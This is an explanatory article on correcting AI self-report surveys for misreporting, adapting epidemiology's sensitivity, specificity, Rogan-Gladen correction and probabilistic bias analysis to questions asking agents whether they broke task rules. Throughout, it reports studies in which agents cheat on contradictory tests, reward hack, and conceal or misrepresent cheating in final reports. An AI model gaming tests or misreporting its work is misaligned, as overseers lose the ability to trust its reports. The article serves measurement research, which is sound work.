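# Correcting AI self-report surveys for misreporting: sensitivity, specificity and probabilistic bias analysis

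## What a self-report survey counts, and the two ways it errs

An AI self-report survey puts questions to AI systems about their own conduct and counts the answers. Did the system cheat on its task? Did it lie to the user? Researchers ask because checking is expensive. A language model that works as an agent, with tools for reading files, writing code and running it, leaves a long log behind, and somebody has to go through that log to find out what happened. One more question costs almost nothing. But the survey counts admissions, and these can differ from acts in two ways: some systems that broke a rule will deny it, and some that kept every rule will say they broke one. ("Admit" and "deny" describe the text a model produces and imply nothing about a conscience behind it.)

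Epidemiologists have dealt with this problem for decades in screening tests, which miss some sick people and flag some healthy ones, so the share who test positive differs from the share who are ill. Rogan and Gladen published the now-standard correction in 1978, and Edwards, Zivich and colleagues explain it in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*. Questionnaires produce the same two kinds of error. *Sources of Error in Substance Use Prevalence Surveys* (Johnson, 2014) reports that people have doubted drug-use surveys for almost as long as the surveys have existed.

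### The unit

Suppose a research team runs 1,000 episodes and asks the agent at the end of each, "Did you break the rules of this task?" *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (Ozer, Demir and Akbas, 2026) uses "episode" to mean one agent's complete attempt at one task under one condition, with no memory of any other episode. If 215 answers are yes, agents reported breaking the rules in 21.5% of episodes, which doesn't mean that 21.5% of models or 21.5% of tasks had a reported violation.

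Correct answers to "how common is cheating?" can differ widely depending on what is counted. Ozer and colleagues tested 44 model versions on 20 small programming tasks, each under three levels of pressure, for 60 episodes per version. In each task, one automatic test contradicted the written instructions, so an agent could pass that test only by cheating. Agents cheated in 1,700 of the 2,640 episodes (64%). Of the 44 versions, 40 (91%) cheated at least once and 5 (11%) cheated in every episode. Across the three pressure levels, the share of episodes with cheating ranged from 61% under a threat of shutdown to 67% after a story of repeated failure.

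A figure based on episodes also depends on how many episodes each model version supplied. Every version supplied 60, so a model that hardly anybody uses counted as much as a popular one. The version explained 44% of the variation in cheating, while the task and pressure together explained only 5%, so replacing a few models would change the overall figure a lot. A team that wants the share of real agent work that breaks rules has to weight each version by its use. From 1,000 episodes of a single model, the team would learn a good deal about that model but very little about models in general. Veterinary researchers tend to report such levels separately. *Estimated Prevalence of Caprine Paratuberculosis in Boer Goat Herds in Missouri, USA* gives separate figures for infected goats overall, infected goats within each herd, and infected herds.

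### Behaviour against report

Suppose the team also has a trustworthy log of all 1,000 episodes, with rule-breaking recorded in 300 of them. Comparing the log with the answers sorts the episodes into four cells (the numbers are invented).

| | Broke the rules | Kept the rules | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admitted it | 180 | 35 | 215 |
| Denied it | 120 | 665 | 785 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

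The true prevalence, π, is the share of episodes in which the behaviour occurred, here 300 in 1,000, or 30%. The apparent prevalence, p*, is the share with a positive report, here 21.5%. A team without the log can measure only p*.

Two rates connect them. Sensitivity (Se) is the probability of a positive report when the behaviour occurred, here 180/300 = 60%. Specificity (Sp) is the probability of a negative report when it did not occur, 665/700 = 95%. The remaining 5%, or 1 − Sp, is the false-admission rate. Put together,

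p* = Se × π + (1 − Sp) × (1 − π) = 0.60 × 0.30 + 0.05 × 0.70 = 0.215.

The first term holds the true admissions and the second the false ones. The correction runs this equation backwards, from p* to π.

Youden's J, defined as Se + Sp − 1, is the difference between how often agents that broke the rules admit it and how often agents that kept the rules falsely report breaking them. Here those rates are 60% and 5%, so J is 0.55. When J is zero, the two groups give positive reports equally often, and p* is the same whatever the true prevalence. For example, an agent that denies everything has 100% specificity but 0% sensitivity, so its answers carry no information about whether it broke the rules.

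Health researchers have filled in this table many times, using a laboratory test instead of the log. *Testing for amphetamine-type stimulant (ATS) use to ascertain validity* compared the answers of 200 young sex workers in Cambodia with urine tests. Of the 28 women who tested positive, 25 had reported use (Se 89%), and of the 172 who tested negative, 166 had reported none (Sp 97%). A cohort study in northwest Iran, *The validity of self-reported drug use with urine test*, found high specificity but low sensitivity. Part of its explanation is that drug use is stigmatized there, whereas an earlier study that found 93% sensitivity took place among Turkmen who use opium as a traditional medicine.

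It is easy to use the wrong denominator when reading a cell of the table. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to follow its answer with a "confession", a second output that training rewards only for honesty. The post sorts the results into the same four cells and gives a "false negative" probability of 4.4%. That is the share of all answers in which the model fails to comply and does not confess. The matching figure in the table above is 120/1,000 = 12%, although the agents denied 40% of their actual rule-breaking. A figure of 4.4% would mean a sensitivity of 90% if models broke instructions in 44% of answers, but 20% if they did so in 5.5%.

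Error rates also apply to a particular unit, such as an episode or a model, and it must be the unit the survey counts. Suppose the team counts models, and scores a model as a rule-breaker if it makes at least one admission in 60 episodes. A model that never breaks a rule but has a 5% false-admission rate per episode will make at least one false admission with probability 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, about 95%, if the errors are independent. A specificity of 95% per episode therefore becomes about 5% per model. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of an AI judge that screens the conversations of transaction agents, has this kind of mismatch. Its detection rate applies to patterns of defects but its prevalence applies to single turns, so the study offers its corrected figures only as an order of magnitude.

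### What counts as an admission

The table assumes that every answer is a yes or a no, but free-text answers are often neither. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sorts confessions into five categories. The model might admit that its bad behaviour broke an objective, mention the behaviour elsewhere without admitting that it broke one, claim to be unsure, leave the behaviour out, or deny it.

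Sensitivity depends on which reports the survey team counts as positive. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026), a test of rule-breaking by agents in realistic work settings, sorted the final reports that followed 20 violations by OpenAI's model gpt-oss-120b. Three disclosed the violation, nine described the action without calling it a violation, seven falsely reported compliance and one didn't mention the action. Sensitivity is 15% (3 of 20) if only open disclosure counts as positive, and 60% (12 of 20) if a plain description of the action also counts.

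A survey needs a separate rule for scoring silence. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) gave three Claude models coding tasks that no correct solution could pass. Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 cheated in 52 cases and mentioned it in none of them in the text they wrote while working. When Ghosh then asked for a final report that covered "anything they should know", all 55 cheats, including three by a smaller model, Haiku 5.5, appeared in the reports. A survey that scored the earlier silence as denial would have put sensitivity near zero, even though the models disclosed every cheat when asked.

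### Acts and tendencies

A question about a tendency ("Would you break the rules?") does not fit the table in the same way as a question about an act ("Did you break the rules?"). Whether the answer about a tendency is true depends on a rate over many situations, not on any single event. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, therefore have models predict rates. One of their tests measures how often, in each subject, a model abandons a correct answer when the user pushes back, and compares those rates with the model's forecast.

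A yes-or-no survey question about a tendency needs a threshold for how often the behavior must occur to count as a yes. In the study by Ozer and colleagues, Qwen3.5 Plus cheated in 40% of its 60 episodes. The answer "no, I would not cheat" would be a false denial if the threshold were 1% of episodes, but not if it were 50%.

The two kinds of report can also differ widely. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol never chose the shortcut in 200 written dilemmas but cheated in 103 of 120 coding episodes. An error rate measured on one kind of question is not a dependable guide to the error rate on the other.

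### Three ways to a wrong denial

The survey counts all 120 denials in the table the same way, whatever caused them. One cause is that the agent does not know it cheated. *BAITBENCH* (2026) plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks. An AI judge then searched the runs for signs that the agent recognised its own reward hacking, meaning that it had scored well on the check without doing the work. Six of seven agents showed such signs in the large majority of these runs, but the seventh, Kimi K2.5, showed none in 47% of its 34. Agents can also lose track of what they did on long tasks. When a log outgrows what a model can take in at once, software replaces the older part with a summary, and the agent continues from that. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) found that some agents double-checked particular claims in such a summary but accepted its answer to one technical question as settled,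 and in the clearest cases treated it as their own finding. If a summary omits the cheating, an agent relying on it won't know there is anything to admit.

An agent can also know exactly what it did but misunderstand the question. In their coding tasks, Ozer and Nti told agents to follow a specification and also told them that the task was accepted when all tests passed, but did not say which took priority. One DeepSeek agent reasoned that "The tests are the source of truth since I can't modify them." An agent with that reading could say in good faith that it hadn't broken the rules. When Ozer and Nti added a passage that put the specification first, cheating fell to zero in 280 episodes, which suggests that much of the earlier cheating happened because the rule was unclear. Johnson notes a similar problem in drug surveys, where the names in a questionnaire often differ from the ones users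 know.

That leaves concealment. Ozer and Nti had two AI judges read the reasoning, code and final report from 467 cheating episodes. In 97% of episodes, the agent recognised in its reasoning that the test conflicted with the specification. In 34%, it recognised the conflict but then either left it out of the report or misrepresented the code there. This is good evidence that agents knowingly leave things out, but weaker evidence about surveys, because nobody had asked these agents a direct question, and Ghosh's Claude models show how much difference a request can make.

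Sensitivity doesn't distinguish between ignorance, misunderstanding and concealment, though they call for different remedies. Giving the agent its full log may cure ignorance, and a better-worded question may cure misunderstanding, but neither gives a agent that is hiding something a reason to stop. The three causes correspond to steps in a model described in *Best practice versus actual practice*, in which survey respondents work out what the question means, retrieve the information, judge whether to tell the truth, and choose a response. Deceit may be the lesser problem in people. *Assessment of rates of recanting and hair testing as a biological measure* cites suggestions that people who deny drug use they once reported do so more from poor comprehension, forgetting or carelessness than on purpose. OpenAI likewise attributes most missed confessions to genuine confusion. Confusion can also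 produce false admissions, as when an agent reads a rule more strictly than the team does.

### Why predictive values do not travel

Somebody who holds one admission wants to know whether to believe it. The positive predictive value (PPV) answers that: it is the share of positive reports that are true, 180/215 = 84% in the table. The negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of denials that are true, 665/785 = 85%. Trevethan (2017), in *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values*, argues that these are the more informative figures in actual screening. For correcting a survey they are treacherous, because they depend on how common the behaviour is. Here are 1,000 episodes at three levels of true prevalence, with Se fixed at 60% and Sp at 95%:

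| True prevalence | Apparent prevalence | True admissions | False admissions | PPV | NPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6.1% | 12 | 49 | 20% | 99% |
| 30% | 21.5% | 180 | 35 | 84% | 85% |
| 70% | 43.5% | 420 | 15 | 97% | 50% |

The agents are equally candid in all three rows, yet an admission is probably false in the first row and very probably true in the last. The survey's error also changes direction, from a raw count three times the real figure at a true prevalence of 2% to one more than a third too low at 70%. At about 11%, the missed cases and the false admissions happen to cancel, so the raw count is correct.

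False admissions distort a survey most when the behaviour is rare, because they come from the many episodes in which it didn't occur. In *Low cigarette smoking prevalence in peri-urban Peru*, self-reports of daily smoking had a specificity of 98.6% against a urine test, but only 72% of the people who called themselves daily smokers tested as such. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), which uses a language model to label content, gives a more extreme example in which a true prevalence of 0.1% and a false-positive rate of 0.1% make about half the measured positives false.

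If the team had measured its predictive values in the 30% setting and applied them to the 2% one, it would have counted 84% of the 61 admissions as true and 15% of the 939 denials as hidden cases, and estimated about 195 rule-breaking episodes when there were 20. The correction uses Se and Sp because each is calculated from a single column of the table, so they don't shift with prevalence in this way. Neither does J, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) reports an argument for choosing AI judges by J for this reason. Other factors can still change both Se and Sp. In *A comparison of self-reported to cotinine-detected smoking status among adults in Georgia*, the same survey identified 83% of the men who smoked and 39% of the women who did.

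## The correction formula and its limits

In *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), Rogan and Gladen call the frequency of positive tests "a bad estimate" of how common a disease is and give a formula to correct it.

### From admissions back to acts

The derivation starts from the earlier equation for p*, which is an instance of the law of total probability:

p* = Se × π + (1 − Sp) × (1 − π).

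Multiplying out and collecting the terms in π gives

p* = (1 − Sp) + (Se + Sp − 1) × π,

and solving for π gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

π = (p* + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

For the 1,000 invented episodes in the earlier table, this is (0.215 − 0.05)/0.55 = 0.30, which is the true figure.

In the middle equation, p* increases linearly with the true share of agents that broke the rules. If no agent broke them, false admissions alone would put p* at 1 − Sp, here 5%. If every agent broke them, p* would equal Se, here 60%. The difference between these two values, 55 points, is Youden's J. The observed 21.5% is 16.5 points above the lower value, so the corrected estimate is 16.5/55, or 30%.

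When J is zero, the formula divides by zero. Rogan and Gladen argued that a procedure only counts as a test if J is positive, but Edwards and colleagues show that the formula also works when J is negative. Suppose agents that broke the rules admit it 5% of the time, while over-scrupulous agents that kept them say they broke them 15% of the time. Then J is −0.10, and an apparent prevalence of 12% corrects to (0.12 − 0.15)/(−0.10) = 30%. The correction works even if agents are dishonest, as long as the two groups report breaking the rules at different rates and the team knows those rates.

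### Where the raw count is right by accident

Setting p* equal to π gives the crossover, the one prevalence at which the raw count is correct:

π = (1 − Sp) / (2 − Se − Sp).

Below this crossover point, false admissions outnumber missed cases, so the raw count is too high; above it, the raw count is too low. With the error rates in the earlier table, the crossover is 0.05/0.45, which gives the 11% mentioned there. A team can tell which side it is on without knowing π, because p* falls on the same side of the crossover as π as long as J is positive.

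Now take a survey with 60 admissions in 1,000 episodes, so that p* is 6%, and suppose that sensitivity is 50%. The corrected figure depends heavily on the specificity:

| Specificity | False admissions expected from 1,000 honest episodes | Crossover | Corrected prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0% | 12.0% |
| 98% | 20 | 3.8% | 8.3% |
| 95% | 50 | 9.1% | 2.2% |
| 93% | 70 | 12.3% | −2.3% |

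Raising the assumed specificity from 95% to 98% makes the corrected prevalence almost four times as high and moves it from below the raw 6% to above it. The team therefore can't tell whether the survey overestimates or underestimates prevalence until it knows the specificity to within a point or two. Sensitivity matters less here. With specificity at 98%, raising sensitivity from 40% to 60% lowers the estimate only from 10.5% to 6.9%.

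### What an impossible value reveals

The number in the last row is negative because the survey found only 60 admissions, whereas at a specificity of 93%, even 1,000 perfectly behaved agents should produce about 70. The formula gives an estimate between 0 and 1 only if p* is at least 1 − Sp and at most Se, as Flor, Weiß and colleagues (2020) set out in *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*. If p* is above Se, the formula returns a prevalence of more than 100%.

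Sometimes this is just chance. If the episodes are independent, the number of false admissions among 1,000 honest ones varies with a standard deviation of about 8, so 60 instead of 70 is unremarkable when agents rarely break the rules. Flor and colleagues simulated about a million data sets from true values that were always compatible with each other, and 4% of the estimates still fell outside the possible range. (That share depends on the scenarios they chose.)

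But if there had been only 20 admissions, chance could not plausibly explain the result, and the 93% would have to be wrong for this survey. Perhaps the team measured it on another model or with a differently worded question. Flor and colleagues suggest that in such cases it may be better not to correct the results until someone has resolved the problem with the error rates.

The usual practice is to replace a negative estimate with zero. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether agents stay within the boundaries of a job, limits its corrected violation rates to between 0 and 1. This produces a valid percentage but hides the warning that the specificity may be wrong, because a reader who sees 0% will assume the agents behaved well. It would be better to print the untruncated figure as well.

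The correction produced impossible values in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (Ravikumar, 2026), which measured how often language models recommend items that do not exist in a catalogue. The study used an AI judge to check the titles and human labels to check the judge. For films, the judge's specificity was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. For toys, where the labels included 41 missing items, the correction changed rates of 49–61% to a plausible 44–65%. Ravikumar kept the raw rates as the main result.

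The same limits can also show that an estimated error rate is wrong before anybody uses it. Edwards and colleagues point out that an observed prevalence rules out some combinations of Se and Sp. If 6% of episodes bring an admission, the false-admission rate can't be much above 6%, so specificity must be about 94% or better, even if earlier tests found a lower value. The survey constrains sensitivity far less, since it could be anywhere from 6% to 100%.

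### Why specificity dominates when the behaviour is rare

Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, work out the error of a raw count as a share of the true prevalence. In the notation used here it is

(p* − π)/π = (1 − Sp)/π − (2 − Se − Sp).

The false-positive rate is the only error rate in the first term, which grows without limit as π shrinks. Missed cases can lower the count by at most 100%. At the earlier example's true prevalence of 0.1% and specificity of 99.9%, a sensitivity of 90% makes the raw count 90% too high. Lowering the sensitivity to 50% reduces the error to about 50%, so the raw count becomes more accurate even though the instrument is worse. Dobi and colleagues, who run such a system at Pinterest, therefore tune their labelling prompts mainly to avoid false positives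 and size their validation samples by the number of negatives they need.

This is a serious problem for AI surveys, because the behaviours people worry about most may be among the rarest. Suppose an agent sabotages its work in one episode in 1,000, and specificity is 98%. In a survey of 1,000 episodes, the team should expect 20 false admissions and at most one true one. Subtracting 20 does not help, because the number of false admissions typically varies by about 4 between surveys, which is enough to hide the one real case.

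*Counting the Uncounted* (2026) searches police crash reports for harm to pregnant women. Because the prevalence is near one in a thousand, it applies the correction only to reports that an initial search has picked out. The apparent prevalence in that group is about a thousand times higher, so a small false-positive rate has little effect on the estimate. An AI survey could similarly question agents only about episodes that an automatic filter has flagged. The corrected figure would then cover only those episodes and omit any rule-breaking the filter missed.

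### Zero admissions

A survey may also produce no admissions. The formula then returns zero if specificity is perfect, whatever the sensitivity, and a negative number otherwise. Neither result shows whether the agents never break the rules or always deny breaking them.

How much a zero rules out depends on the sensitivity. If agents never make false admissions, the chance of seeing no admissions in n episodes is (1 − Se × π)ⁿ, which drops below 5% once Se × π passes about 3/n. In 1,000 episodes, zero admissions therefore rule out a prevalence above roughly 0.3% divided by Se:

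- 0.6% if sensitivity is 50%
- 6% if it is 5%
- 30% if it is 1%

If sensitivity could be zero, the survey rules out nothing.

*Catching One in Five* reports a case of this with an AI system that takes food and drink orders. An automatic gate flagged none of 100 conversations, but human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in them. In a set of 220 conversations, the system's AI judge noted a suspected bug in 125, but none of these notes reached the gate because the developers had connected it only to crashes and hard checks. The study concludes that a zero rate cannot bound the true rate without independent human data. This is true when the gate's sensitivity is unknown, but a team that has reliably measured a sensitivity of 50% can still use the 0.6% limit above.

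When the gate does flag something, the formula can at least scale up the flag rate. By the same study's calculation, a flag rate of 10%, with a sensitivity of about 20% and a specificity of 95% or more, would mean a true prevalence of between 29% and 56%.

### How uncertain the corrected figure is

If the team knows Se and Sp exactly, the variance of the estimate from n episodes is

Var = p*(1 − p*) / (n × J²).

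The numerator and n give the ordinary sampling variance of a percentage. J² appears because the correction divides by J, so an error of one point in p* becomes an error of 1/J points in the estimate, and the variance is multiplied by 1/J². In the running example with 98% specificity, J is 0.48, so the standard error grows from 0.75 points for the raw percentage to 1.6 points for the corrected one. To get back to 0.75 points, the team would need about 4.3 times as many episodes (1/0.48²). At a J of 0.1, it would need 100 times as many.

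In practice somebody has to estimate the error rates from validation data, cases that have both a self-report and a trusted record of what happened. If these include m episodes with the behaviour and r without it, the variance becomes

Var = [ p*(1 − p*)/n + π² × Se(1 − Se)/m + (1 − π)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/r ] / J².

The weights again show why specificity matters so much for rare behaviour. An error in sensitivity affects only the episodes in which the behaviour occurred, so its weight is π², while an error in specificity affects all the others, so its weight is (1 − π)². Suppose the team in the running example validated its question on 100 dishonest and 100 honest episodes. The standard error would double to 3.2 points, and 69% of the variance would come from the specificity estimate. Making the survey ten times larger would lower the standard error only to 2.9 points, whereas validating on ten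 times as many honest episodes would lower it to 2.0.

Edwards and colleagues work through an example with similar proportions. In a health survey in East Africa, 225 pregnant participants took a rapid HIV test and 12 (5.3%) tested positive. In a separate validation study, the rapid test detected 208 of 221 infections, a sensitivity of 94.1%, and gave a negative result for 31 of 32 uninfected people, a specificity of 96.9%. (The article's text misprints the first denominator as 208 + 31, but its table and result both fit 221.) The corrected prevalence is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 points and a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 9.7%.

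About 80% of that variance comes from the 32 uninfected people. One of them tested positive. If none had, the corrected prevalence would be 5.7%, and if two had, it would be −1.0%. When Edwards and colleagues reweighted the sample to account for the 19 participants who refused the test, the estimate rose only from 2.4% to 2.5%.

The variance formula also fails in a common situation. If the validation data contain no false positives, the estimated specificity is 100% and Sp(1 − Sp) is zero, so the calculation leaves out the uncertainty about specificity, even if the team checked only ten honest episodes. *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies* (Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos, 2020) shows how much this can matter, using approximate figures from a Spanish COVID-19 survey of 61,075 people in which about 5% tested positive. The test's estimated specificity was 100%, but the confidence interval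 went down to 96.5%. With the estimated sensitivity of 82%, a specificity of 100% gives a corrected prevalence of 6.1%, while a specificity of 96.5% gives 1.9%. The survey's large sample does not narrow that gap. Izbicki and colleagues recommend carrying the uncertainty about the error rates into the result, which is what probabilistic bias analysis does.

In simulations by Flor and colleagues, the 95% interval that Rogan and Gladen proposed contained the true prevalence much less than 95% of the time. A Bayesian interval and a newer one by Lang and Reiczigel both came close to 95%.

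### The formula in AI evaluation

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) brought Lang and Reiczigel's interval to AI research in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. Developers often have one language model grade another's answers and report the share it marks correct. Lee and colleagues treat this share as an apparent prevalence, estimate the grading model's sensitivity and specificity from answers that humans have also graded, and apply the Rogan–Gladen formula.

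Their interval uses the variance formula above with small adjustments. Before calculating it, they add one right and one wrong judgment to each half of the validation data, so that a judge who made no errors in validation is not assumed to be perfect. They also add about two positive and two negative results to the main data, shift the centre of the interval slightly, and cut the interval off at 0 and 1.

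In the running example, with 100 honest and 100 dishonest validation episodes, the plain variance formula gives an interval from 2% to 15%. Lee and colleagues' method gives a slightly lower interval, from 0% to 14%, mostly because its adjustment lowers the specificity from 98% to 97%. The raw rate of 6% had a much narrower interval, from 4.5% to 7.5%, but it described only admissions.

Lee and colleagues tested the method on a simulated judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. The crossover is 0.3/0.4, or 75%, so the raw score overstates any true accuracy below that. They tried 21 levels of true accuracy, each with 1,000 test answers and 200 validation answers, and repeated every simulation 10,000 times. The corrected 95% interval contained the true accuracy close to 95% of the time at every level. The interval around the raw score almost never contained it,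 except at a few levels. More test answers would make this worse, because they narrow the interval without removing the bias.

The method also did well on real data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models answered better. The corrected intervals contained the true win rate 95–99% of the time. But they were 18 to 27 points wide, and human labels alone would have given a more precise estimate on this data.

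All of this assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates in the validation data and in the test. The share of correct answers need not be the same in both. In another simulation where it differed, the estimator stayed unbiased, while methods that rely on predictive values were biased. However, Lee and colleagues warn that the length or style of an answer could change the error rates. Evaluators can at least keep a judge and its prompt fixed, since the judge is a separate model, whereas in a self-report survey the agent under study is itself the instrument.

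Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich (2026), in *AuAu*, use the same correction, which they call the "adjusted count method", to audit 17 language models for authoritarian tendencies. In one part of the audit, the models respond in their own words to statements from psychological questionnaires, and a response counts as authoritarian only if three AI judges agree. This rule keeps the false-positive rate at 3% but catches only 38% of authoritarian responses, so J is 0.35. The corrected rate for EuroLLM 9B is 52%, which corresponds to a raw rate of roughly 21%. The interval for the corrected rate runs from 33% to 100%, which is enough to conclude that the tendency is common in this test but not to estimate the rate precisely.

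Comparisons between two systems or conditions are harder still, because the difference carries the uncertainty of both corrected figures. When *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) corrected the two arms of one such comparison separately, the interval for the difference ran from −15 to +20 points, and the paper concludes that the correction "cannot support a headline". *ScopeBench* also doesn't rely on the correction for its main result, which is its agents' uncorrected violation rate, reported next to a lower bound from violations that a program can verify. It uses the corrected rate only to show how much the judge's errors might matter.

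## Probabilistic bias analysis step by step

The corrections so far need a figure for each error rate, or validation data to estimate it. A team that surveys AI agents may have neither. It may be able to defend only a range, such as a specificity between 90% and 100% because false admissions are uncommon. In the running example, with 60 admissions in 1,000 episodes and a sensitivity of 50%, the corrected prevalence could then be anywhere from −10% to 12%.

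The team could print a table of results for several specificities, like the one in the previous section. Lash, Fox and colleagues (2014), in *Good practices for quantitative bias analysis*, call this a multidimensional analysis. It shows the range of possible answers but not which are likely. Probabilistic bias analysis shows both. The team states how plausible it finds each error rate, and a computer makes the correction thousands of times with rates drawn in those proportions.

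### The algorithm

Fox, Lash and Greenland published the standard version in 2005, and Columbia Public Health's *Probabilistic Sensitivity Analysis of Misclassification* sets out its steps. They wrote it for studies that relate an exposure to a disease. For a single prevalence it comes down to this:

1. Choose a probability distribution for Se and another for Sp. These are the priors.
2. Draw one value from each.
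3. Correct the observed prevalence with that pair, using the Rogan–Gladen formula.
4. Add sampling error.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many thousands of times.
6. Report the median of the results, with the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as a 95% interval.

Take the running example with sensitivity fixed at 50% and a uniform prior for specificity, so that every value from 0.90 to 1 is equally likely. The formula simplifies to

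π = (Sp − 0.94) / (Sp − 0.50).

If the first draw of specificity is 0.97, the corrected prevalence is 0.03/0.47, or 6.4%. A second draw of 0.99 gives 10.2%, and a third of 0.92 gives −4.8%. Every draw below 0.94 gives a negative prevalence, which is impossible. These make up 40% of the draws, and analysts usually discard them.

A reader can check the final result without a computer. The corrected prevalence always rises with specificity, so the median specificity produces the median prevalence, and the same goes for any other percentile. The draws that remain are uniform between 0.94 and 1:

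| Percentile of the remaining draws | Specificity | Corrected prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5th | 0.9415 | 0.0015/0.4415 = 0.3% |
| 50th | 0.9700 | 0.0300/0.4700 = 6.4% |
| 97.5th | 0.9985 | 0.0585/0.4985 = 11.7% |

The main result is the interval, which shows that, given what the team knows about its question, the true rate of rule-breaking could be almost zero or twice the raw 6%. The median is close to the raw figure, so looking at it alone could make the correction seem to have made little difference.

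### Sampling error

So far the calculation has treated the apparent prevalence of 6% as exact. To add sampling error, the computer also draws a new apparent prevalence each time, as if the team had run another 1,000 episodes. The upper end of the interval then rises from 11.7% to about 13%, while the median and the lower end hardly change. Uncertainty about specificity was already far larger than the sampling error.

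An interval that accounts for misreporting but not chance can be too narrow. The guide to episensr, a package for this kind of analysis in the programming language R, uses a study of smoking in pregnancy and breast cancer as an example. The observed odds ratio (the odds of cancer among smokers divided by the odds among non-smokers) is 0.95, with an interval from 0.81 to 1.13. Correcting for misreported smoking alone gives 0.93, with an interval from 0.85 to 0.95. Including sampling error widens that interval to 0.77 to 1.09, so the result is no longer firm evidence that smokers had less breast cancer.

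Columbia Public Health describes a shortcut in which the program multiplies the standard error by a random number and subtracts the result from each corrected estimate. For a prevalence, the program has to use the standard error of the corrected figure, not the smaller standard error of the raw figure. Corbin, Haslett and colleagues (2017), in *A comparison of sensitivity-specificity imputation, direct imputation and fully Bayesian analysis*, warn that the shortcut can seriously understate random error when that error isn't small, and they prefer to resample the data.

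The original algorithm also relabels the individual records, a step that isn't necessary for estimating a single prevalence. At a specificity of 97%, for example, about 32 of the 60 admissions would be true, and about 32 of the 940 denials would be false. The program therefore keeps each admission as a case with a probability of 53% and turns each denial into a case with a probability of 3.4%. This produces a complete corrected data set, which a team could use to examine whether rule-breaking varies with the task or the model. *Exposure misclassification of self-reported vegetarian diet and its impact on health outcomes* applies this version to human self-reports. It compares what people call their diet with 24-hour accounts of what they ate, and relabelling lets it keep the survey weights and the other variables in its models. Fox, Maclehose and Lash, in *SAS and R code for probabilistic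 quantitative bias analysis*, provide code that analysts can adapt to their own data.

### Choosing the priors

A uniform prior requires only a minimum and a maximum, but its abrupt cutoffs are implausible. In the running example, it makes a specificity of 90.1% just as likely as 97%, and 89.9% impossible.

A trapezoidal prior makes values near its limits less likely than those in the middle. Its four numbers are the minimum, the start and end of a flat stretch where all values are equally likely, and the maximum. *Psychological stress documentation and subsequent risk of chronic inflammatory skin diseases* uses one for the sensitivity of stress diagnoses in medical records, with the numbers 0.75, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95. Two-thirds of the draws then fall between 0.80 and 0.90, and a sixth fall on each side. The same study fixes specificity at 100%, on the grounds that doctors rarely record such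 a diagnosis by mistake. A team surveying AI agents should hesitate to copy that. In the running example, fixing specificity at 100% would reduce the analysis to a single answer, 12%, the highest that a sensitivity of 50% allows.

When there are validation data, the natural choice is a beta distribution, a flexible two-parameter distribution over values between 0 and 1. Starting from Beta(1, 1), which is uniform, each correct answer in the validation data adds 1 to the first parameter and each wrong answer adds 1 to the second. If a team asks about 100 honest episodes and gets 98 correct denials and 2 false admissions, its distribution for specificity is Beta(99, 3), which has a mean of 97% and puts 95% of its weight between 93.0% and 99.4%.

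This avoids the failure described in the previous section, where a validation sample without errors makes specificity look certain. With a uniform prior, ten honest episodes with no false admissions give Beta(11, 1), which still allows for a specificity as low as 72%. With so few cases, the choice of prior matters a lot. Many analysts use the Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), which gives Beta(10.5, 0.5) instead. In the running example, 51% of draws from Beta(11, 1) would be impossible, compared with 26% from Beta(10.5, 0.5).

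Here is what three priors for specificity do to the running example, with sensitivity still at 50% and before sampling error:

| Prior for specificity | Impossible draws | Median | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 0.90 to 1 | 40% | 6.4% | 0.3% to 11.7% |
| Trapezoidal (0.94, 0.96, 0.98, 1) | none | 6.4% | 1.4% to 10.9% |
| Beta(99, 3) | 5% | 7.3% | 1.1% to 10.9% |

The three agree fairly well because they all put most of their weight on about the same range. A team that disagrees about the shape of its prior can run the analysis with each candidate and report all the results. Greenland (2014) recommends this in *Sensitivity Analysis and Bias Analysis* and adds that readers should ideally be able to enter their own priors.

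Greenland worries more about priors that are too narrow. A 95% confidence interval from one study does not justify 95% confidence in another setting, because the error rate may differ there. Beta(99, 3) therefore suits a survey of the same model with the same question. For a different model, the team should use a wider prior, but it can't work out how much wider from the validation counts.

### Drawing the two rates together

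Step 2 of the algorithm draws sensitivity and specificity separately, which assumes that the two are unrelated. Greenland calls such independent priors "grossly unrealistic". Stricter criteria for a positive result lower sensitivity and raise specificity, while a more accurate instrument raises both.

Both patterns could arise in a survey of agents. Suppose the team doesn't know how agents will interpret its question. If they read it narrowly, sensitivity might be 40% and specificity 99%. If they read it broadly and report every doubtful step, the figures might be 60% and 95%. If 6% of responses are admissions, the narrow reading gives a prevalence of 12.8% and the broad one 1.8%. Now suppose the team is instead unsure how well the agents remember their own actions. Poor memory might mean 40% sensitivity and 95% specificity, which gives a prevalence of 2.9%. Good memory might mean 60% and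 99%, which gives 8.5%. The same four values produce a spread of 11 percentage points in the first case and less than 6 in the second.

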